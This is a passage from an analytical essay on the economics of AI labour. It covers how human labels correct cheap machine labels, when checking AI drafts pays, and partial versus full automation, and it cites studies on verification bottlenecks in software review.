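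Under the variance formula, a cheap measurement that cost $1 instead of 5 cents would be worth buying only if its correlation with the expensive one were above about 0.75. At a correlation of 0.8, it would cut the cost of reaching a given precision by 8%, compared with 54% at 5 cents. Language models can read the same letter or medical record that a person would read, for a few cents, so a cheap measurement no longer has to be a crude one. But they can't read what nobody has written down, so if a household's spending wasn't recorded, researchers still have to predict it from possessions.

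### Choosing which cases people label

Random sampling uses as much human effort on cases the machine labels well as on those it labels badly. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out how to choose which cases go to the expensive rater when the total budget is fixed. Their simpler policy gives every case the same chance, which is 7.5% for the prices and correlation above, the same ratio as 176 to 2,350. Their active policy makes the chance proportional to the typical size of the cheap rater's error on that kind of case. When that error is above a threshold, the expensive rater labels every case of that kind.

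Sending difficult cases to people more often would distort the average, so the method divides each error a person finds by the case's chance of being sent to a person. An error on a case with a 1 in 40 chance counts 40 times.

Suppose that on two thirds of cases the machine's typical error is 0.2 standard deviations of the human ratings, and on the other third it is a full standard deviation, no better than guessing the average. The overall correlation is still 0.8. The best policy sends people 2.5% of the easy cases and 12.5% of the hard ones. Under this policy, $1,000 buys 171 human labels and 2,930 machine labels, together worth about 670 human labels instead of 430. People must label a few easy cases when the aim is to estimate an average, because a small bias across two thirds of the cases would otherwise go unnoticed. In deferral, where the aim is to decide each case well, the machine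 can handle all the easy cases.

In the main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users judge chatbots side by side. The active policy brought the typical error down to 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. However, both raters were AI systems. The expensive one was a majority vote of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict them.

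Another test used real human labels of whether a system's answers to questions were correct and supported by a source document. People labelled the first 200 examples so that the researchers could estimate the settings for the policy for choosing which cases people would label. Combining human and machine labels still beat using human labels alone, but choosing the cases was only slightly better than having people label a fixed random share.

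The experiments suggest that the active policy is worthwhile when the cheap rater mostly agrees with the expensive one, costs far less, and makes errors clustered in cases that can be identified in advance. Identifying those cases was the main weakness, and the policy would often have done much better if the researchers had known the true errors beforehand. Poor error estimates only widen the interval under this policy, but in deferral they lead to wrong decisions.

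### Several models at different prices

Buyers can also choose among models. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how many cases to give to each model, or to several at once, under one budget. In their three experiments, the best plan relied on cheap models when the budget was small and added expensive ones as it grew. It had lower error than any fixed choice of models at every budget tested.

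More expensive models did not always produce more useful labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels correlated no better with human labels than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. In a test on mathematical proofs, a model that reasoned for longer agreed more closely with the correct labels but was not always less biased. The correction removes this bias, so a buyer should compare models by their correlation with human labels and their price.

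In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose which models to use for each case and the probability of getting a human label for it. Across 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, their intervals were on average about 20% narrower than those from human labels alone at the same cost. Matching that width with human labels alone would take roughly 55% more of them. The original method, used with the cheap model and no λ, gave intervals 5% wider than human labels alone.

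These figures leave out the labels needed to set up the method. The datasets also came with known answers, such as whether a bank customer had opened an account, so the tests involved no human labelling or human error.

### When the human labels mislead

The correction fails if the human-labelled cases differ from the rest. Suppose the staff had picked the 400 shortest letters, on which the model overstated the billing share by only 2 points. The corrected estimate would be 28% instead of 24%, and its interval would look just as trustworthy. Staff may deliberately read more letters of one kind, but only if they record each letter's chance of selection so that they can weight the results. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* extends the method to such samples. Mozer notes that the correction can also fail less visibly, because companies often update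 their language models without notice. The errors measured on the labelled cases may then come from a different version of the model than the one that labelled the rest.

Comparisons between groups can be biased even when the human-labelled sample is random. Suppose a trial of a writing course uses a model to score essays. Students who took the course deserve 75 on average and the others 70. The model scores the second group correctly but overrates the structure that the course teaches, so it gives the first group 78. With equal numbers of human-scored essays from each group, a single correction takes 1.5 points off both averages, so the course appears to add 8 points when it really adds 5. Mozer proves that more human labels do not reduce this bias. Calculating a separate correction for each group fixes the problem, but each correction then uses only half the human labels.

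The method treats human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 machine-labelled cases, with two human coders also labelling about a tenth of them. They estimated how strongly one characteristic affected the label, where the true effect was 1. Correcting the machine labels with the coders' majority vote left the estimate far too low, and none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 runs contained the true value. Majority voting did not help because both coders tended to mislabel the same difficult cases. Estimates of the share of positive cases were closer to the truth because the coders' false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, but the intervals contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time.

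Chew and Williams have experts settle a random sample of the cases that the coders labelled. They use these rulings to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the machine's. This restored the intervals' coverage to about 95%. Where the coders' labels carried useful information, the error was 10% to 17% lower than with the experts' rulings alone. The coders' labels added almost nothing when the coders were unreliable and expert rulings were scarce.

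They recommend that experts see mostly cases on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, since coders can make the same mistake. In their simulations, having coders label 10% to 20% of all cases and experts rule on 10% to 25% of those labelled cases worked well. If the experts are themselves biased, the final estimate has the same bias, and a larger sample will not reveal it.

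## Choosing how much of a task to automate

The simplest way to automate a job is to let an AI system try it once, check the result, and do the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let p be the AI's chance of success, A the cost of its attempt, V the checking time and H the time the job takes by hand, with all costs in minutes of the person's time. The plan takes an average of

A + V + (1 − p)H,

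which is less than H when p is greater than (A + V)/H.

A person can do a job in 120 minutes, or have an AI try it first, spend 20 minutes checking the result, and do the job themselves if the AI failed. If the AI's bill equals one minute of the person's pay, the AI is worth trying when it succeeds more than 21/120 = 17.5% of the time. If checking takes 90 minutes, it has to succeed more than about 76% of the time. At a 50% success rate, trying the AI first saves an average of 39 minutes a job with the short check and loses 31 with the long one. Making the AI free would lower either threshold by less than one percentage point, so for work like this the checking time matters far more than the price of the AI.

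A person can also keep asking for new attempts until one passes, which takes (A + V)/p minutes on average. This is less than H under the same condition, so retries multiply both the gain from a good AI and the loss from a poor one. With the 90-minute check and a 50% success rate, retrying takes 182 minutes on average. That estimate is optimistic because AI agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same jobs.

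### OpenAI's scenarios

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to real office work. They collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks they analysed, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 in pay, while an expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a draft. The AI therefore had to succeed at least 27% of the time to save time. In the table, a speed of 1 means as fast as working without AI.

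| Model | Drafts rated better than the professional's | AI cost per draft | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A draft from GPT-5 cost 76 cents, and checking it cost more than a hundred times as much.

The scenario is pessimistic in assuming that the professional redoes from scratch every draft that isn't better than their own work. A second group of experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, most often as acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, that would be at most 18% of all drafts, and trying GPT-5 once would be about 2.2 times as fast as working by hand. Reviewers would probably also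 get quicker with practice. But the scenario is optimistic in assuming that reviewers catch every bad draft, and it leaves out the damage a catastrophic one could do.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considered a range of repair times instead of assuming that a failed draft must be fully redone. If repair takes anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, GPT-5 makes the work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast. Even if every draft were perfect, the work would be only 3.56 times as fast, because 109 minutes of checking and about 4.5 minutes of waiting would remain. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that AI could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the AI's own time.

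By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, experts rated that model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons, against 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Putting 84.9% into the one-try formula gives a speedup of about 2.4 times, though the 84.9% counts ties as successes and the 2025 table doesn't. The task would still take 170 minutes, 109 of them spent checking. Even a perfect AI would raise the speedup only to 3.7 times unless checking also got faster.

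Stricter grading gives much lower success rates. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations from September 2026 on professional spreadsheets, with five attempts at each task. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median pass rate was 19.3%. If checking a spreadsheet took the same share of working time as checking a GDPval draft, only three of the 20 would clear the 27% threshold.

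### How much checking to pay for

The rule above assumes that a check takes a fixed time and catches every mistake. In practice, people choose how long to check and miss some mistakes. Lijo analysed a trial in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that researchers had picked because the model did badly on it. These consultants finished in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60% were right, compared with 84.5%. Using AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 errors, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 47 minutes to fix.

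Lijo also worked out how long a sensible person would check. Suppose that finding a mistake takes five minutes on average when there is one, fixing it takes 10, and dealing with a missed one takes 600. The chance of missing a mistake after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/5). It's worth checking until another minute would save less than a minute of later work on average. That happens after 5 × ln(q/0.0085) minutes, where q is the share of drafts with a mistake and 0.0085 is 5/(600 − 10). If q is below 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time.

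| Drafts with a mistake | Best checking time | Drafts released with a mistake | Total time saved if finding a mistake takes 4 minutes, not 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 3.7 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 2.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 0.3 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none |

Between the first row and the third, the AI becomes 30 times less likely to make a mistake, but the released work gets no better because the person checks less. The last column shows that the ability to check quickly becomes less valuable as the AI improves, so within this range the AI substitutes for checking skill. People also have to check drafts to find out whether the AI is reliable enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. To be 95% sure that it is, someone would need to examine 352 drafts in a row without finding a mistake.

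The 0.85% is constant under the assumed shape of the detection curve, but Lijo found that it drifts under other shapes. A more robust result is that people who overrate the AI work faster and let more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer in place of a person, on 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer let them through in 22.5% of briefs. At the prices given in the prompt, the shorter checks saved about 21 minutes a brief, while the errors were equivalent to losing 135 minutes.

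### Choosing the AI's accuracy

The try-then-repair rule takes the AI's success rate as given. A firm that adapts its own system can also decide how accurate to make it, and Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model that decision for tasks that involve looking at things. The firm starts with an existing image-recognition model and trains it further on examples from the task. It chooses the accuracy a that minimises

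(1 − δ × r(a)) × L + κ(a).

L is the pay for doing the whole task by hand, and δ (delta) is the share of the task that depends on sight. The AI saves a share r(a) of that visual work, so the first term is the pay for the remaining human work. κ (kappa) is the cost of building and running the AI system.

To estimate κ, the researchers trained an image model in 80 different settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data, the length of training and the size of the model. They fitted the uncertainty left in its answers with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the inputs to training:

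uncertainty left ∝ α/D^x + β/T^y + σ/M^z + G.

D is the number of training examples, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. As each input grows, its fraction shrinks more and more slowly, and the other two fractions don't change. In a task with two categories and no tolerance for error, a small system saves 80.4% of the human work. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large saves 91.1%, but needs about 100 times the computation to train. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the saving from 35.1% to 75.1%.

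Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that can be counted in yes-or-no questions, to convert accuracy into saved time. Suppose a worker sorts parts into 16 equally common kinds. Identifying a part takes four questions, since each halves the possibilities. If the AI narrows the choice to two equally likely kinds, one question remains, and the AI has saved three quarters of the work. Workers make mistakes too, so the standard is usually lower than certainty. If their normal performance leaves half a question's worth of uncertainty, the AI has saved (4 − 1)/(4 − 0.5) = 86% of the work they would have done.

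The evidence that time is proportional to entropy comes largely from experiments on quick choices, where reaction times rise linearly with uncertainty. The time it takes to inspect a truck may not follow that pattern. The formula also has the worker start from the AI's shortlist but doesn't account for the chance that the right answer isn't on it. It has no term for checking the AI's output, which was by far the largest cost of using AI in OpenAI's scenarios.

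Savings grow roughly in proportion to the uncertainty removed, but the cost of removing it rises steeply. The cheapest arrangement therefore depends on how much pay the task involves. The table uses assumed AI costs for an entirely visual task, with totals in thousands of dollars.

| Pay for doing it all by hand | No AI | AI saves 50%, costs 60 | AI saves 80%, costs 80 | AI saves 95%, costs 140 | AI saves 100%, costs 400 | Cheapest |
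|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 85 | 90 | 142.5 | 400 | No automation |
| 300 | 300 | 210 | 140 | 155 | 400 | Partial, 80% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 560 | 280 | 190 | 400 | Partial, 95% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,060 | 2,080 | 640 | 400 | Full |

For the smallest job, even a basic system costs more than the pay it could save. For the next two, the firm stops improving accuracy when doing so costs more than it saves. Raising accuracy from 95% to 100% costs another $260,000 and saves 5% of the pay, so it is worthwhile only when the pay exceeds $5.2 million.

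Li and colleagues model people and AI as perfect substitutes, yet they describe partial automation as a sign that the two are complementary. Nothing in the model makes an extra hour of human work more valuable. People keep part of the task because replacing them in that part costs too much.

### Eleven per cent of exposed pay

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes on each task and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. The AI model GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves, how many categories each judgement has and how much of the task is visual, and five researchers checked its answers. For example, a light truck driver's vehicle inspection involves about 20 yes-or-no judgements. Each task averaged about ten survey answers, so the accuracy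 targets are rough.

If each firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that goes to these visual tasks, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate none of these tasks, because most firms are too small to afford the fixed cost of a system. The worthwhile share would rise to 96.7% if all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared one system per task, and to 99.6% if one system served the whole economy. Visual tasks are a small part of all work, so even then the saving would be less than 4% of total US pay.

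The number of categories in a task explains much of the difference between occupations. With systems shared across an industry, AI would take over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time. Nearly all of this would be full automation, because most of their tasks involve ten or fewer categories. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks with about 250 categories each. AI would take over roughly 6% of their working time, and neither task would be fully automated.

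### Whether partial automation lasts

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this when each firm builds its own systems, because most of the worthwhile automation is then partial. But when one system serves the whole economy, 95.8% of the pay for exposed tasks goes to tasks that are cheapest to automate fully, and partial automation accounts for only 3.8%. Even the partial systems shared within an industry do 93.4% of the visual work on average.

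So the conclusion depends on who pays the fixed cost. Companies that sell general models already spread development costs over millions of customers, so their situation is closer to the economy-wide case than to the firm-level one. A firm that can send its photographs to such a model may not need to train anything. Li and colleagues accept that general models are accurate enough for some tasks, but they expect many others to need further training.

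Falling AI prices have the same effect as sharing. In the table of assumed costs, dividing every AI cost by ten has the same effect on the cheapest choice as multiplying pay by ten. The $1 million job would move from 95% to full automation, and the $50,000 job from none to 95%. If AI costs keep falling relative to pay, each job moves through partial automation to full automation, unless some other cost prevents it.

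Li and colleagues also hold wages, the list of tasks and the amount of work fixed. Cheaper inspection may lead firms to inspect more, which would spread the fixed cost over more work and favour full automation. Lower wages for people who compete with the AI would slow automation. New tasks could give people other work, but would not keep them in the old tasks.

The better case for lasting partial automation is that agents make mistakes and people have to check their work. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, an essay from February 2026, argues that an agent's cost per success rises much faster than the length of the job, while a person's cost rises in proportion to it. Suppose an agent costs $5 for each hour's worth of work and has a 10% chance of ruining the job in each hour. A person costs $100 an hour, and checking the agent's output takes an hour. On a 40-hour job the agent succeeds 1.5% of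 the time, so a good result costs about $20,000 in retries and checks, against $4,000 if a person does the job. Splitting the job into five equal parts and checking each one lowers the total to about $1,600, 71% of which pays for human checking.

With these numbers, partial automation is the cheapest plan, and it remains so when the chance of ruin falls to 5% an hour. At 1%, handing over the whole job with a single check is cheaper, at about $450 compared with about $760 for the five checked parts. The example assumes that one hour is enough to check 40 hours of work, which favours the single handover. The essay predicted that agents would not complete month-long plans half the time until about January 2029, though such forecasts go out of date quickly. It also acknowledged that its argument would fail if agents learned to stay coherent over long tasks as people do.

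### What agents cost in 2026

For well-defined jobs, agents now cost little compared with professional pay. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), agents built models for analysing satellite and aerial images. Each run cost between $40 and $191 in model fees with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and between $7 and $27 with the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, not counting the computing used to train the image models. At $150 an hour, $191 buys about 76 minutes of an engineer's time. Runs had a budget of 12 hours, but half of the improvement typically came within 0.8 hours and 90% within 4.0, so the agents' progress had diminishing returns, like the scaling law.

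Failed attempts add to the cost of automating a task. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write training tasks for language models and included the cost of rejected work in its totals. Each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent, and more expensive agents did not reliably produce better work. Two agents with almost equal scores differed in cost by a factor of 2.3.

Buyers can also choose a model's effort setting for each task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the average cost and time per task in its test suite at $6.24 and 22 minutes at the model's highest setting, and $1.42 and 3.6 minutes at its lowest. This is the accuracy choice in Li and colleagues' model, except that a customer can now make it for each job without training anything.

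Open-ended research is a harder test of automation. The evaluation group METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to speed up an already highly tuned version of the program, with a budget of up to $10,000. An agent that spent the full amount would need a gain of about 4% to match people on cost. The Decoder reports that agents' contributions had been small so far.

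Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's graphs of the length of tasks agents can complete leave out what the work costs. If the cost grows faster than the length, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. The graphs also make agents look more capable than they would be at most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score.

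Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that computing cost his team far more than its employees did, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its bill may include training models as well as running agents. The agents could still be worth the money, since a high bill could mean that each employee is directing a lot of machine work.

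The labour cost of using agents is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear on the AI bill. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) ran an engineering agent on a small device and found that electricity was the smallest cost and labour the largest. Someone had to write and calibrate a verification script before the first usable result, and each new type of task needs another. This is the kind of fixed cost that kept most firms from automating in Li and colleagues' results, and a cheaper general model does not remove it. A firm with thousands of similar jobs can spread the cost of one script across them, while a firm with a dozen may find it cheaper to check each result by hand or not use the agent.

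Supervision also limits how many agents are worth running. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of developers with agents in eight roles, such as adding features and fixing bugs. Some agents cost money only when they produce something, so they sit idle at no charge once developers have more output than they can supervise. Others cost a flat amount each week, so adding more keeps raising the bill after the benefit has levelled off.

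## How cheaper machine work changes the value of human work

When developers can start more agents than they can supervise, supervision is the bottleneck, the step that limits how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose a consultant's report takes 10 hours and AI takes over 8 of them at no cost. The consultant now finishes a report every 2 hours, so output per human hour rises fivefold. Improving the AI's part of the work can't raise that output further.

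Skill at the part left to the human matters far more than before. Without the AI, a consultant who learned to do that part in 1 hour instead of 2 would cut the job from 10 hours to 9 and produce 11% more. With the AI doing the other 8 hours of work, the same improvement doubles the consultant's output, while skill at the work the AI does no longer adds anything.

Consultants won't necessarily work more hours in total. A hundred reports used to take 1,000 hours and now take 200, so total hours rise only if customers buy more than 500 reports. If the consultant's time is the only cost and competition forces consultants to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to a fifth. How many more reports customers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

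| Elasticity of demand | Reports sold (100 before) | Human hours (1,000 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 | 447 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,118 | 2,236 |

Productivity rises fivefold in every row, while employment can more than double or fall by half. A worker produces five times as many reports an hour, but each sells for a fifth of the old price, so an hour's work brings in the same revenue as before. Pay rises only if too few people can do the remaining 2 hours of work.

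Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers many more miles, and people then flew so much more that the number of pilots grew (Brynjolfsson, 2022, *The Turing Trap*). There are signs that cheaper software work is also creating extra demand. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with its AI model, Claude. Much of this work was small tools and data dashboards. Work that nobody thought worth doing at the old cost is probably worth less than the average task, so the value of the work grows by less than the number of tasks.

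### Jobs in which every part has to be good

A consultant with spare hours could also use them to make each report better. Gans and Goldfarb build their model of automation around this choice. They start from Kremer's O-ring idea that one bad task spoils the rest. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and, whenever a machine takes over a task, spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks.

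Suppose a job has five tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker spends on it, and output is the five qualities multiplied together. A worker with 10 hours spends 2 on each task and produces 2⁵ = 32. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 2, the same as the worker.

| Tasks the machine does | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Value of extra human time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
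| 0 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 78 | 31 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 148 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | 16 |
| 5 | none | 32 | 0 |

Automating three tasks raises output more than sixfold, although the machine does them no better than the worker did. The gain comes from the worker's extra time on the other two tasks. Automating the first task adds 46 and automating the second adds 70, so the return from automating one task depends on whether the other is automated. If the machine cost 55 per task, automating one task would lose money and automating two would make a small profit. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, and may do so suddenly even though the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their chaining model, in which the sudden gain comes from neighbouring steps sharing a single check.

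The last column shows the wages the theory predicts if pay follows the value of an extra hour. Pay rises at first, because the machine amplifies the worker's time on the remaining tasks, and falls once few tasks are left. A firm with this machine would stop at three tasks. A machine of quality above 10 would do even the last task better than a person who gave it all 10 hours, so extra human time would be worth nothing.

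Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect partial automation to raise labour income in many cases. They also argue that the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the tasks AI could do in each occupation, overstate how many people it will displace. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor on the same effect: automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

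Wages across a whole economy can follow the same path. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and assumes that machines steadily take over more demanding tasks. In this model, wages rise at low levels of automation and fall at high ones, and they can fall before machines are able to do every task. Machines eventually do all the work if there is a limit to how demanding tasks can be, but otherwise some work always remains for people.

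### When checking is the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that verification remains the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Some tasks, such as drafting a short email, are cheap both to automate and to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and they expect this group to grow as agents take on longer jobs.

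Suppose a firm has 100 hours of expert time a week and each report takes an hour to check. It can release 100 checked reports whether its agents write 200 or 20,000, so making reports cheaper to write doesn't raise that number. The firm can release more by skipping the checks. Say a good report earns $200, one report in ten is bad, and a bad one does $5,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $500. An hour of checking costs $150. The firm earns $30 per report written if it checks every report and discards the bad ones, and $130 if it skips the checks. Counting all the damage, each unchecked report causes an average net loss of $320. Catalini and colleagues call the damage that falls on other people a "Trojan Horse" externality, and recommend liability rules that would make firms pay for it.

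They expect pay for any work that a metric can capture to fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the work used to require. The gains go to people who can verify machine work, who accept legal responsibility for it, or who do work that nobody has found a way to measure. They doubt that the verifiers' position is secure, because firms that stop giving beginners routine work will not train the next generation of experts, and today's experts produce the data used to train the machines that will replace them. The second effect appeared on a small scale in the picture-sorting system of Jakubik and colleagues, where each human label reduced the need for the next.

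The argument depends on checking staying slow and agents staying unreliable. Lijo's calculation of checking times showed that quick checking loses value as mistakes become rare, so an hour of checking would be worth less if agents became much more reliable, even if each check took as long. Some work also needs no expert to check it. A computer can run a program's tests or verify a formal proof at almost no cost, and then someone only has to make sure that the tests or the theorem capture what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because the two can share blind spots. There is some support for this, since agents running the same model tend to fail on the same jobs, but the concern does not apply to a proof checker. Expert time should therefore stay most valuable in work like legal advice or product strategy, where no mechanical test exists and mistakes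 take a long time to show.

### Which workers gain

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), model firms as hierarchies in which less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to experts. Suppose each worker meets 10 problems a day and solves 8, and an expert can answer 20 questions a day. One expert can then support 10 workers, and together they solve 100 problems. If AI agents replace the workers and solve 9 problems in 10, the expert can support 20 agents and the total rises to 200. The expert's knowledge becomes more valuable, while the less knowledgeable workers compete with software that does their job.

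If AI can only advise people, a person who used to solve 5 problems in 10 might now solve 8, and no AI agents compete for the job. Ide and Talamàs find that advice-only AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI.

David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation can raise or lower an occupation's pay, depending on which tasks it removes. If software takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the difficult cases remain, so fewer people are qualified for the job and they earn more. If satellite navigation replaces a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets, many more people can do the job and the pay falls. Autor and Thompson tested this on four decades of changes in US occupations. Wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed the tasks that needed little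 expertise, and the reverse happened where it had removed the expert tasks.

The bottleneck arithmetic leaves out how hard the remaining work is. The consultant's last 2 hours set the pace of the job whether the work is easy or hard, but they raise pay only if it is hard. If the consultant spends them formatting the report and emailing it to the client, AI has made the consultant more productive but also easier to replace.

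Better AI can also narrow the gap in output between two workers and then widen it again. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine, whichever is better. Suppose output is research skill times writing skill. Ana has 8 for research and 3 for writing, and Ben has 2 and 4, so Ana produces 24 and Ben 8. A tool that does research at level 6 doesn't help Ana but raises Ben's output to 24, equal to hers. A tool at level 12 replaces both people's research, and then Ben produces 48 and Ana 36. The effect of a new tool on the gap therefore depends as much on which skills it replaces as on how good it is, and an experiment with one tool is a poor guide to the effect of another.

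### Code written and code shipped

Software offers the best evidence on bottlenecks, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers' output before and after adopting AI tools with that of similar developers. Commits, the changes developers save, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The increase reached 140% when developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% when they also added agents that work on their own.

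Later stages of software development gained much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers using AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. For the latest tools alone, Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no increase in total app use.

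They attribute this to weak links, steps that still depend on people and hold back the rest. Economists measure how well one input can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which firms shift the mix towards an input when that input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other. For AI and human effort in software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate 0.25, which is very low. If the two inputs start with equal weight, the standard formula for output is then

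(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI work and H is human effort. Starting from A = H = 1, the table shows what happens when AI work rises by 180%, compared with a case in which the elasticity is 2.

| | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output | 24% | 79% |
| Rise in the value of extra human effort | 137% | 34% |
| Human share of the value produced (50% before) | 96% | 37% |

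With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%. AI work raises the value of an extra hour of human work in both columns, but people's share of the value grows only in the first. Economists usually call two inputs complements only when the elasticity is below 1, so a finding of "strong complementarities" is a claim about both shares and the value of an extra hour.

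An elasticity measured in the first years of a technology is probably lower than it will be later, because firms have not yet changed how they review, test and sell software. The researchers expect better AI to take over some of the steps that now hold releases back. The comparison also depends on developers who adopted AI being similar to those who did not, but a developer may adopt a new tool just as a busy project begins. The app figures also leave out tools that people write for their own use. Still, they suggest that demand for new apps is far less elastic than it would need to be to increase the employment of developers, because people have limited time to spend on their phones.

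*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect, did double. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

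The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. Automated review replaced part of the human work. The company kept up with the increased number of changes by letting changes bypass human review, as the model of Catalini and colleagues would predict for a firm whose checkers are overloaded.

The damage they predict did not show up in the study's measures. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose 1.4-fold per developer while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so developers undid a smaller share of changes. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little. It may also be that more faults went unnoticed, and so were not reverted, because fewer people were reading the code closely. The revert data fit both explanations, and faults that make a program harder to modify may take years to matter.

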